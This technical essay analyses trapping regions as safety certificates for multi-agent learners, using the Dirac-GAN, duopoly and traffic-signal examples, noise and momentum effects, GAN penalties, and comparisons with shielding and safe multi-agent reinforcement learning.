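| a = 0.2 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.2 | below 0.16 |

The exception is ε = 0.04 with a = 0.1. At the corner (0.1, −0.1), the penalty and the other agent's effect cancel exactly, so ψ does not change and the learner stays on the boundary. This is a tangency, so the box is not a trapping region and, in exact arithmetic, the algorithm would never finish. The reported step-size limit for this case, 10⁻¹⁷, is about the gap between neighbouring numbers near 0.1 in standard computer arithmetic, so rounding error probably explains why the algorithm stopped and accepted the box.

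The paper also gives the boxes as [−0.1, 0.1]⁴ and [−0.2, 0.2]⁴, but the exponent should be 2 because the system has two parameters. The short conference version, *Safety Guarantees in Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023), has the same exponent and also lists ε = 0.04 as verified.

The paper's step-size limits are again very cautious. For a = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the margin m is 0.012, the largest component of F is 0.052, and 0.58 is a valid Lipschitz constant. The formula m/(LM) gives a limit of about 0.4, whereas the paper reports 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. The 1/L argument gives a higher limit if we use only the rate at which each agent's direction changes with its own parameter. That rate is at most 12a², or 0.48, so any step size up to about 2 keeps the learners in the box.

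They also prove that the square with a = √ε is a trapping region for every positive ε, which fits the rule because ε is less than 4ε. The rule also allows any a above √ε/2, so the square can be almost half as wide. Rectangles and off-centre boxes are subject to the same limit. Let s be the shortest distance from the equilibrium to any face. On that face, the isolation inequality requires 4s³ to exceed ε times the distance to another face, which is at least s, so s must be greater than √ε/2.

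### Whether a Lyapunov function is possible

Czechowski and Oliehoek present the example as one that Lyapunov methods cannot handle. The caption of their plot says that "a construction of a Lyapunov function is impossible" in such a non-convergent case. But in continuous time there is a very simple one. The squared distance ψ² + θ² changes at the rate

2ψ(−4ψ³ − εθ) + 2θ(−4θ³ + εψ) = −8(ψ⁴ + θ⁴)

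because the terms with ε cancel. This rate is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so every continuous-time trajectory converges to it, from any starting point and for any ε.

With a fixed step size, the claim is correct for a function that decreases until learning stops. Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that, for every positive γ and ε, a learner close enough to the equilibrium moves away from it. Almost no trajectory can then converge, whereas trajectories would converge if such a function existed. Their proof gives the growth factor of the squared distance as 1 + εγ, but expanding the update gives 1 + ε²γ². The conclusion still holds, but the distance grows much more slowly. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, a learner very close to the equilibrium needs about 650 million rounds to double its distance, compared with roughly 30,000 under their factor.

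The finite step is therefore the only cause of the cycle, and we can estimate the cycle's size. If r is the distance from the equilibrium, one update changes r² by

−8γ(ψ⁴ + θ⁴) + γ²‖F‖²

The first term is the pull of the penalties, and the second is the outward error of a straight step along a curved path. Near the equilibrium the motion is almost pure rotation at speed εr, so the second term is about γ²ε²r². Over a full lap, ψ⁴ + θ⁴ averages ¾r⁴, so the first term averages −6γr⁴. The two cancel when

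r = ε√(γ/6).

For ε = 0.1 and the reported step limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, the radius is about 0.0009. The verified box extends 0.2 in each direction, more than 200 times the radius. To make the cycle a tenth as wide as the box, a designer would have to raise γ to about 0.24, more than 500 times the reported limit.

The learners also approach this cycle very slowly, because the pull of the penalties shrinks with the cube of the distance from the equilibrium. After a million rounds at the reported step limit, a learner that starts 0.2 from the equilibrium is still about 0.02 away. An observer who stopped there would see slow convergence and no sign of a cycle.

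If the learners take turns updating, the cycle disappears. The rotation alone would then keep them on an ellipse, as in the xy game, but the penalties pull them inward, so the joint policy converges to the equilibrium when the steps are small. It also converges with simultaneous updates if the step sizes shrink slowly enough, because the cycle shrinks with them.

### Discs instead of boxes

The squared distance to the equilibrium is useful even though it does not keep falling all the way to zero. Because ψ⁴ + θ⁴ is at least ½r⁴, for small γ the distance falls in every round where r exceeds about ½ε√γ. Any disc with a slightly larger radius is therefore a trapping region. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, a radius of 0.0011 is enough, and every trajectory that starts in Czechowski and Oliehoek's box eventually enters this disc. The smallest square that traps learning extends 0.158 in each direction,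 about 140 times as far, and a smaller step size does not shrink this square.

Boxes are so loose here because, at a corner of the square, the other agent's push is strongest and only the penalty opposes it. On a disc, the rotation carries the learners along the edge, so the penalty only has to outweigh the small error of a finite step.

A small disc may fail as a trapping region if the agents use different step sizes, but a designer who knows the ratio of those step sizes can use a matching ellipse.

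The box proves containment, and the Lyapunov function of the continuous system leads to a far smaller trapping region, so a designer can predict almost exactly where the joint policy will end up. The example therefore gives no reason to choose between trapping regions and Lyapunov functions.

### Drift caused by finite steps

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, studied the same effect in general. They look for a modified differential equation whose solution follows the discrete updates more closely than ẋ = F(x) does. For simultaneous steps of equal size, it is

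ẋ = F(x) − (γ/2)J_F(x)F(x)

where J_F is the Jacobian of F. Over one step, this equation differs from the true update by an error proportional to γ³, compared with γ² for the original equation. The added term is the drift.

In the xy game, F(x, y) = (−y, x) and J_F F = −(x, y). The modified equation therefore adds an outward drift of (γ/2)(x, y) to the original rotation, which agrees to leading order with the growth of 1 + γ² per round. In the regularised Dirac-GAN, the drift near the equilibrium is (γε²/2)(ψ, θ), and balancing it against the penalties gives the same cycle radius as before.

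In a zero-sum game with simultaneous steps, the drift has two parts for each player. The first pushes the player toward parameters where its own slope is small, and the second toward parameters where the opponent's slope is large. The second part can turn a stable equilibrium into an unstable one. With alternating steps, it is weaker for the player who moves second, and it changes sign if the first player's step size is more than half the second player's.

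Rosca and colleagues then used plain gradient steps to train GANs with millions of parameters per player on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Simultaneous steps gave clearly worse images than alternating ones, as measured by the Inception Score, an automatic rating of quality and variety. A more exact numerical method with far less drift also did better than simultaneous steps. When the researchers added terms to the losses to cancel the harmful part of the drift, simultaneous training reached the same peak score as Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes, but it took longer and varied more between runs.

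These experiments measured image scores, not whether the weights converged, and their learning curves show only the best tenth of the models in each setting. The result also depended on the game, since taking turns made little difference when the generator used the non-saturating loss, a common alternative.

### Penalties that give convergence

The fourth powers in Czechowski and Oliehoek's losses are too weak near the equilibrium to stop the spiral, since their pull fades faster than the distance. A quadratic penalty does not have this problem. Mescheder and colleagues penalise the discriminator's slope with respect to the data, which in the Dirac-GAN adds (c/2)ψ² to the discriminator's loss, where c is the weight of the penalty. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium become

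−c/2 ± √(c²/4 − f′(0)²)

and both have negative real parts for every positive c. Learning then converges from nearby if the steps are small enough. At c = 2|f′(0)| the rotation near the equilibrium disappears altogether.

With the Wasserstein loss the system is linear, so it converges from every starting point if the step size γ is small enough. For c up to 2, γ must be below c. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, each round reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by 4 per cent, if distance is measured with a suitable elliptical norm.

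Yet this convergent system has no trapping box. The generator's direction is −ψ, which does not depend on θ, but a trapping box would require it to be negative at the upper limit for θ and positive at the lower limit for every permitted ψ. Suitable filled ellipses do trap the learners, because a stable linear update maps them into their own interiors. The three versions of the Wasserstein Dirac-GAN differ as follows when both players take small, simultaneous steps of a fixed size.

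| Penalty | Is there a trapping box? | Is there a trapping region of another shape? | Does learning converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No, it spirals outward |
| Fourth powers of both parameters | Yes, if it is wide enough | Yes, discs | No, it approaches a small cycle |
| Square of the discriminator's slope | No | Yes, ellipses | Yes |

A designer who tested only boxes would accept the version that cycles and reject the one that converges.

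### Local guarantees for larger GANs

For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues study two penalties. R₁ is proportional to the average squared slope of the discriminator's score at real items, and R₂ is the same quantity at synthetic items. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to (c/2)ψ². The penalties are meant to flatten the discriminator around the data once the generator has matched them, so that the discriminator no longer pushes the generator away.

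Their main theorem shows that gradient learning with either penalty converges at an exponential rate if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, whether simultaneous or alternating. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small deviation from it, and that some smoothness conditions hold.

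The theorem matters most for data such as photographs, which occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. A discriminator can slope steeply away from this surface without changing its scores on the data, just as ψ can stay large in the Dirac-GAN when θ is zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had already proved that GANs with the original loss converge locally without a penalty when the data spread out smoothly in every direction.

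Of the other remedies analysed, adding random noise to real and synthetic items gives local convergence with the original loss, but a popular penalty called WGAN-GP does not. WGAN-GP pulls the steepness of the discriminator towards 1 instead of 0, so the discriminator still pushes on the generator at the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP had still worked well in practice.

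Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller*, aim for convergence from any starting point. They add random noise to the parameters. The noise grows with distance from the equilibrium and vanishes there. They claim that the Dirac-GAN in continuous time then converges exponentially fast from any starting point. They also report faster training and smaller oscillations in tests on image generators.

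This kind of convergence does not keep the learners within bounds. With the Wasserstein loss, the rotation leaves the distance unchanged, and the noise changes the distance but not its expected value. It follows that, although the distance goes to zero with probability one, it first reaches ten times its starting value in one run out of ten, whatever the strength of the noise.

### Stable training and missing data

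*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan et al., 2025) combines R₁ and R₂ with a relativistic loss. In the usual loss, the discriminator scores each item separately, so the generator can succeed by moving all its output just past a single dividing line. It may then ignore whole kinds of real data (mode dropping). The relativistic loss uses f(D(G(z)) − D(x)), which compares each synthetic item with a real one.

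Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without a penalty. In the Dirac setting, this loss differs from the original only by a constant, so learning follows the same circular paths. They also extend the local convergence theorem to the relativistic loss with an R₁ or R₂ penalty, under similar assumptions.

They tested the losses on StackedMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in 1,000 equally common combinations. A separate classifier identified which combinations each generator produced.

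| Loss | Penalty | Outcome | Combinations produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R₁ | Diverged early | – |
| Relativistic | R₁ | Diverged early | – |
| Original | R₁ and R₂ | Stable | 693 |
| Relativistic | R₁ and R₂ | Stable | 1,000 |

The runs with R₁ alone diverged, even though R₁ is enough for the local theorem. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Huang and colleagues explain that the networks start far from any equilibrium, where a penalty on real items does little to control the discriminator's slope at synthetic ones, and this slope exploded. A theorem about the neighbourhood of an equilibrium cannot address this failure, but a proof of containment that covered the usual starting points would have.

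R₁ alone is sometimes strong enough. Mescheder and colleagues used it to train stable generators for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for faces at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They note that no available measure reliably detects non-convergence in such large models, so "stable" here means training did not visibly break down.

With a modern network design, the new baseline produced all 1,000 combinations and matched their frequencies more closely than the first version did. On a standard set of face images, it had a Fréchet Inception distance of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN. This distance measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested the method on high-resolution ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

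### What a box would mean for a full-size GAN

In the Dirac-GAN, the generator's parameter is also its output, so a box with |θ| ≤ 0.2 guarantees that no synthetic item is more than 0.2 away from the data. An image generator's weights don't directly measure its images' distance from the data. The network with the original loss and both penalties trained stably but left out 307 of the 1,000 combinations, and a proof that its weights stayed within limits would not have revealed this. To guarantee quality or variety, a designer would also have to prove that every setting of the weights inside the box produces acceptable images.

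Common network designs create a more basic obstacle, which follows from the definition of a trapping region. Many networks, including those of Huang and colleagues, use units whose output doubles when their total input doubles. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and constant term by any positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network still computes the same function. So if one setting of the weights is a learning equilibrium for plain gradient learning, every rescaled setting is one too, and these settings form a curve that extends to infinity.

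A convex trapping region must contain an equilibrium in its interior. If that equilibrium lies on such a curve, the curve must cross the region's boundary. Learners at the crossing point don't move, which is not allowed on the boundary of a trapping region. The only exceptions are equilibria in which all the weights into and out of every such unit are zero, and a network with those weights ignores its input. So no box containing a useful equilibrium can be a trapping region for these networks. R₁ and R₂ don't change this, because they depend only on the function the discriminator computes. A direct penalty on the weights, like the fourth powers in the small example, would remove the symmetry.

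Even then, checking the box would take a great deal of computation. In the design that Huang and colleagues compared with StyleGAN2 at equal size, the two networks together have about 46 million weights, so a box has about 92 million faces. A check would need at least one gradient calculation for each face.

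## Noise, changing agents and other limits of the certificate

The isolation inequalities apply to learners that know their slopes exactly, keep no memory of earlier rounds and face conditions that never change. Real learners rarely meet all three requirements, so the value of a checked box depends on how far learners can depart from them and still stay inside it.

### Errors smaller than the margin

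A learner that estimates its slope from data moves along F_k(x) + e_k, where e_k is the error. Suppose no error is larger than e, and e is smaller than the margin m. By the 1/L argument, a point at distance d from a face then moves towards it by at most γ(Ld − m + e). For γ up to 1/L this is less than d, so the box still traps learning. Only the size of the errors matters, so they may be biased, correlated or even chosen by an adversary. In the duopoly, firm 1 can misjudge its slope by any amount below 0.12 and firm 2 by any amount below 0.115.

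Traffic controllers may make much larger errors on a street than in a simulator. A controller that compares two splits 0.1 seconds apart divides the difference in reward by 0.1, which multiplies any error in that difference by ten. A simulator can run both splits with identical arrivals, but on a street the controller would have to try them on different days, and traffic may vary far more between days than a tenth of a second of green would change it. Since Czechowski and Oliehoek do not report the margin of the traffic box, we can't tell how much error it tolerates.

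### Errors of any size

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every round carries some chance of an error large enough to push the learners out of the box. If this chance is at least p > 0 from every point inside, the probability of staying for n rounds is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With a fixed step size, the learners therefore eventually leave with probability one.

The firms may take a very long time to exceed their limits. Suppose each firm in the duopoly starts near the equilibrium and estimates its slope with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3, well above the margin. By a standard approximation, firm 2 first exceeds its limit after an average of about 200,000 rounds with γ = 0.01, and about a billion with γ = 0.005. Smaller steps lengthen this time so much because the firms average over more errors before their outputs change appreciably.

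*Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) shows that, in general, the probability of leaving a region around a stable equilibrium within a fixed amount of continuous time is roughly e^(−I/γ) for a small constant step γ, where I measures how improbable the likeliest way out is. If there are several attractors, noise can also move a learner from one to another. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) shows that a single learner with constant steps spends most of its time near attractors. The paper also estimates the probabilities of moving between them.

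The variance of the noise isn't enough to predict escape. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points* (2026) compares four kinds of noise with equal variance, using 1,024 simulated runs of 20,000 updates for each. The learner stayed close to its starting area with uniform noise, which has a maximum size, but escaped in many runs with Gaussian, logistic and Laplace noise, which have no maximum. The experiment concerns a single learner with shrinking steps near a point that repels it, so for trapping regions it supports the distinction between bounded and unbounded noise only by analogy. The four distributions also differ in how often they produce large errors.

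### Containment with high probability

If the steps shrink, the total effect of the noise can stay small enough for the learners to remain in a region forever with high probability. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves such a result for stochastic games, in which the players' actions also change the state of the game. After each episode, the players update their policies along estimated gradients, with step size γ_n = γ/(n + m)^p in episode n, where ½ < p ≤ 1. Here m is a constant that delays the start of the schedule, not the margin.

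The theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium x\* surrounded by a ball of radius ϱ in which F always points partly towards x\*. This is a stronger condition than the isolation inequalities, which apply only to a boundary. The players start in a smaller ball of radius √(2a). The probability that they ever leave the larger ball is then at most

(1/a) Σ_n [γ_n B_n W + γ_n²(W²σ_n² + (3/2)(G² + B_n² + σ_n²))]

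where B_n bounds the bias of the gradient estimate, σ_n² bounds its variance, G is the largest length of F, and W is the greatest distance between any two joint policies. The sum is finite if the bias fades fast enough and the variance does not grow too fast, and a larger m makes it as small as desired.

The proof follows half the squared distance from the equilibrium. F can only reduce this quantity inside the ball, so the players can leave only if the accumulated errors become too large. If those errors stay within the tolerance a, half the squared distance never exceeds 2a + √a. The ball must therefore satisfy 2a + √a ≤ ϱ²/2. (The paper prints the condition as 2a + √a < ϱ, which is too weak for small balls.)

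For example, suppose there are two players with two actions each and a single state, so W = 2. Let G, σ_n and γ all equal 1, with no bias and p = 1. To stay within 0.5 of the equilibrium, the players must start within about 0.146 of it, which gives a ≈ 0.0107. The probability of leaving is then at most about 653/m. Reducing this bound to 1 per cent requires m ≈ 65,000, so the first step is about 0.000015, and the players need over 100,000 episodes to cover one unit of continuous time. The actual probability may be lower, so larger steps may be safe in practice.

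The variance is much larger when players see only their rewards. A common estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies the total reward of an episode by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. Its variance can grow without limit as the probability of some action approaches zero. Players can avoid this by choosing a random action a fraction ε of the time, though this adds some bias. Giannou and colleagues then bound the variance by 24A²/(εζ⁴) for a player with A actions, where ζ is the smallest chance that the game ends after a step. With two actions and ε = ζ = 0.1, the bound is 9.6 million.

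An unlucky run of noise can drive the players away from an equilibrium, however close to it they start, if the noise is strong enough to overcome the inward pull. This can't happen if the errors always stay below the margin.

*On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (Kamal, 2010) covers attractors in general, which need not be points. The lock-in probability is the probability that a noisy learner converges to an attractor if it is in the attractor's basin at round n₀. The basin is the set of points from which noise-free learning would reach the attractor. The proof divides continuous time into blocks of equal length and, in each block, compares the noisy trajectory with a noise-free one from the same starting point. The noise-free trajectory ends some distance inside the region, so if the noise moves the learner by less than that distance,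 the next block also starts inside. The learner may briefly move just outside the region during a block, so a designer should leave some space between the checked region and the real safety limit.

The chance of failure falls at a rate that depends on the noise. *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula* (Thoppe and Borkar, 2015) improves Kamal's bound for equilibrium points and reviews earlier results. For a step size of 1/n in round n, the bounds have the following forms, up to constant factors.

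| Noise | Attractor | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limited variance | Any | 1/n₀ |
| Large errors exponentially rare | Any | e^(−c·n₀^(1/4)) |
| Large errors exponentially rare | Stable point | √n₀ · e^(−c√n₀) |
| Limited size | Any | e^(−c·n₀) |

The constant c differs between rows and depends on the learning system. Thoppe and Borkar also note that a suitable starting region inside the basin is often hard to find. A checked trapping region can help, because it lies in the basin of the attracting set it contains. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) derives a lower bound on the lock-in probability for noise that is correlated over time, as when one hour's queues affect the next hour's rewards.

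A simpler remedy is to reset each parameter to the nearest permitted value whenever it leaves its interval. In a box, each agent can do this alone, and containment then holds for noise of any size. A road authority that can dictate the controllers' code should probably require such a limit anyway. But resetting changes the learning rule, and learners may stay at a limit instead of approaching an equilibrium inside the box. If the isolation inequalities hold and the errors stay below the margin, learners that start inside the box never trigger the reset.

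### Optimisers that remember

Many learners use momentum, which carries part of the last movement into the next one. Each parameter x_k then has a velocity v_k, and the update is

v_k ← βv_k + F_k(x), then x_k ← x_k + γv_k

with β between 0 and 1. Two groups of learners with the same joint policy but different velocities now move to different places, so a check on the joint policy alone is no longer enough.

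In the duopoly, momentum can carry the firms out of the certified region even when the step size is well within the usual limit. Suppose β = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, and the firms start at rest at the corner (0.15, 0.1). Firm 2's direction turns inward long before its output reaches its limit of 0.3, but by then the output has built up enough speed to pass the limit in round 7 and peak at about 0.323 in round 9. The firms eventually converge.

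The argument about errors also shows how much momentum a box can tolerate. If no component of F exceeds M in the box, velocities that start at zero never exceed M/(1 − β). The part carried over from the last round therefore acts like an error of at most βM/(1 − β). This is below the margin m if

β < m/(m + M).

For the duopoly, the limit is about 0.29. The trapping region is then a box with 2N coordinates that bounds both policies and velocities. With heavier momentum, a region of another shape may still work. The duopoly has trapping ellipsoids in the four-dimensional space of outputs and velocities, but a designer must choose one whose outputs all lie within the safe bounds.

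Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the slope and one of its square, which triples the number of coordinates. For four traffic controllers, a grid with five values per coordinate would need about 49 million points on each face instead of 125. *Asymptotic study of stochastic adaptive algorithm in non-convex landscape* (2020) uses this kind of larger space to study how an adaptive learner leaves the neighbourhood of an unstable point.

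### When the agents or the demand change

A certificate covers one learning operator F, and a new agent, a new reward or a shift in demand can change F. If the trapping region is a box and one agent changes its reward or learning rule, only that agent needs a new check, as long as it still respects its interval.

However, the other agents' checks may fail if the same values of an agent's parameter start to produce different behaviour. Suppose a neighbouring controller switches from a 60-second cycle to a 90-second one. Its north–south green may still be between 20 and 40 seconds, but it now gives east–west traffic 50 to 70 seconds, so vehicles reach the next junction in a different pattern. That junction's controller then has to repeat its check, even though its neighbour's interval is the same.

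A new agent adds a coordinate to the joint policy. The new agent must pass its own check, and every agent it affects must account for it. If a third firm enters the duopoly and each unit it sells lowers firm 1's price by 0.2, firm 1's inequalities still hold as long as the new firm produces less than 0.7. Firm 1 can work this out from the margin in its inequalities without repeating the full calculation.

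The margin also absorbs moderate shifts in demand. In the duopoly, the price that customers would pay if neither firm produced anything is 1. The box still traps both firms if this price is anywhere strictly between 0.86 and 1.115, even if it changes every round. For the traffic network, a designer could treat demand as an additional coordinate that no agent controls. Checking five levels of demand would increase the number of evaluations from 1,000 to 5,000. After a larger shift, such as a stadium event that requires 45 seconds of green in one direction, the controllers may leave the box as they learn. An agent can watch for this by checking the sign of its slope whenever it comes close to a limit. If the slope there points outward by more than estimation error could explain, the certificate no longer holds.

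### Parameters and behaviour

Containment makes a system safe only if every joint policy in the region is acceptable. In the traffic example, the parameter is the green time itself, so containment in the box gives the authority the minimum green time it asked for. It doesn't limit how long drivers wait, because a long queue may need several cycles to clear.

The certificate covers the splits that the controllers adopt, not those they try while estimating their slopes. A controller at 39.95 seconds that tests a split 0.1 seconds longer gives the other street only 19.95 seconds. The designer can prevent this by lowering the upper limit of the box by 0.1 seconds. Exploration matters more when the parameters are probabilities. A box that limits a dangerous action to a probability of 1 per cent still allows it about ten times in a thousand decisions.

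With neural networks, even narrow limits on the weights may allow very different behaviour. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 internal signals, each equal to 1. If every weight may move by 0.01 in either direction, the output may move by 10 in either direction. Behaviour is easier to trace to the weights if an agent retrains only its last layer, as Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest. The earlier layers then produce fixed signals for a given input, so the range of outputs over the box is easy to calculate. A designer would still need to cover every input the agent might meet. If all the layers learn, a proof about behaviour has to cover every combination of weights in the box as well as every input, which is much harder than verifying one finished network.

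### Approval before deployment

Czechowski and Oliehoek propose advance approval for automated road users, and the same approach looks feasible for four signal controllers. The authority could set the interval at 20 to 40 seconds, and each supplier could check its own controller without showing its code to competitors.

The authority would need to know each controller's reward, learning rule and step sizes, whether its optimiser has memory, and how large its estimation errors can be. It would also need to know the range of demand that the check covers, and to have a simulator that reproduces how drivers respond to new signal timings. The controllers would have to start inside the box, and suppliers would have to report software updates.

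Approving the learning algorithms of cars would be much harder. The number of cars on a road changes from minute to minute, so the joint policy has no fixed set of coordinates. Manufacturers also use different networks, so one company could not use limits on another's weights to predict how that company's cars will drive. The authority would have to set common limits on behaviour, such as a minimum following distance. A manufacturer could plausibly prove that a car respects such a limit if the car learns only its following distance. Nobody has shown how to prove this for a car that retrains its whole driving network.

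### Methods that change the learners

Other safety methods constrain how agents learn or act instead of checking the learners as they are. A shield, for example, blocks unsafe actions. If its model is accurate, the shield provides protection from the first action, but only while it is running.

Constrained policy optimisation maximises reward subject to a limit on the expected number of unsafe events per episode. It restricts the size of each policy update so that the limit still holds, at least approximately, afterwards. Because the limit applies to an average, a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode permits a policy that crashes once in every ten episodes.

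*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires safety in every state that the agents visit. A state is a condition of the world, such as the position and speed of a car, while a point in a trapping region is a set of policies. The agents have to stay in a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states that some joint policy can keep them in forever. Avoiding unsafe states isn't enough, because an unsafe state may already be inevitable. For example, a car heading for a wall five metres away at 100 km/h hasn't crashed, but the driver can no longer avoid a crash.

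Each agent has a safety policy and a task policy. The agents first improve their safety policies one at a time, which enlarges the set of states that they can keep safe. They then improve their task policies one at a time, choosing only actions that lead to another state in the set. Outside the set they follow their safety policies. Taking turns keeps the calculation manageable because four agents with five actions each compare 20 options per state instead of 625 combinations.

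The task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase the shared reward by changing its own policy without breaking the shared safety constraint. The safe set may be smaller than the largest possible one. For example, two robots carrying a plank may avoid a wall only if both turn at once. If neither gains by turning alone, the algorithm may never find this joint turn.

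| Method | What it limits | Guarantee during learning | Guarantee after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapping region | Policy parameters | Parameters stay in the region | The same; learning need not stop |
| Shielding | Actions | No unsafe action, if the model is right | The same, while the shield runs |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Expected cost per episode | Average cost approximately within the limit | The same, but no promise for a single episode |
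| Li and Azizan's exact method | States visited | Safe from any state in the set found so far | The same, plus a generalised Nash equilibrium |

Li and Azizan's proofs require a shared reward, finitely many states and actions, and exact calculations. The agents must also coordinate their updates, so they aren't independent learners. For larger problems, Li and Azizan replace the exact calculations with neural networks and acknowledge that this version loses the strict convergence guarantee.

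In tests on three simulated robots, with two to four agents controlling different joints, the neural version earned much higher rewards than two existing safe-learning methods. By the end of training, it broke the constraints no more often than either of them. With a running robot called HalfCheetah, however, it broke them more often early in training than one of those methods, a multi-agent form of constrained policy optimisation. The agents learned to run fast before they learned to stay under the speed limit.
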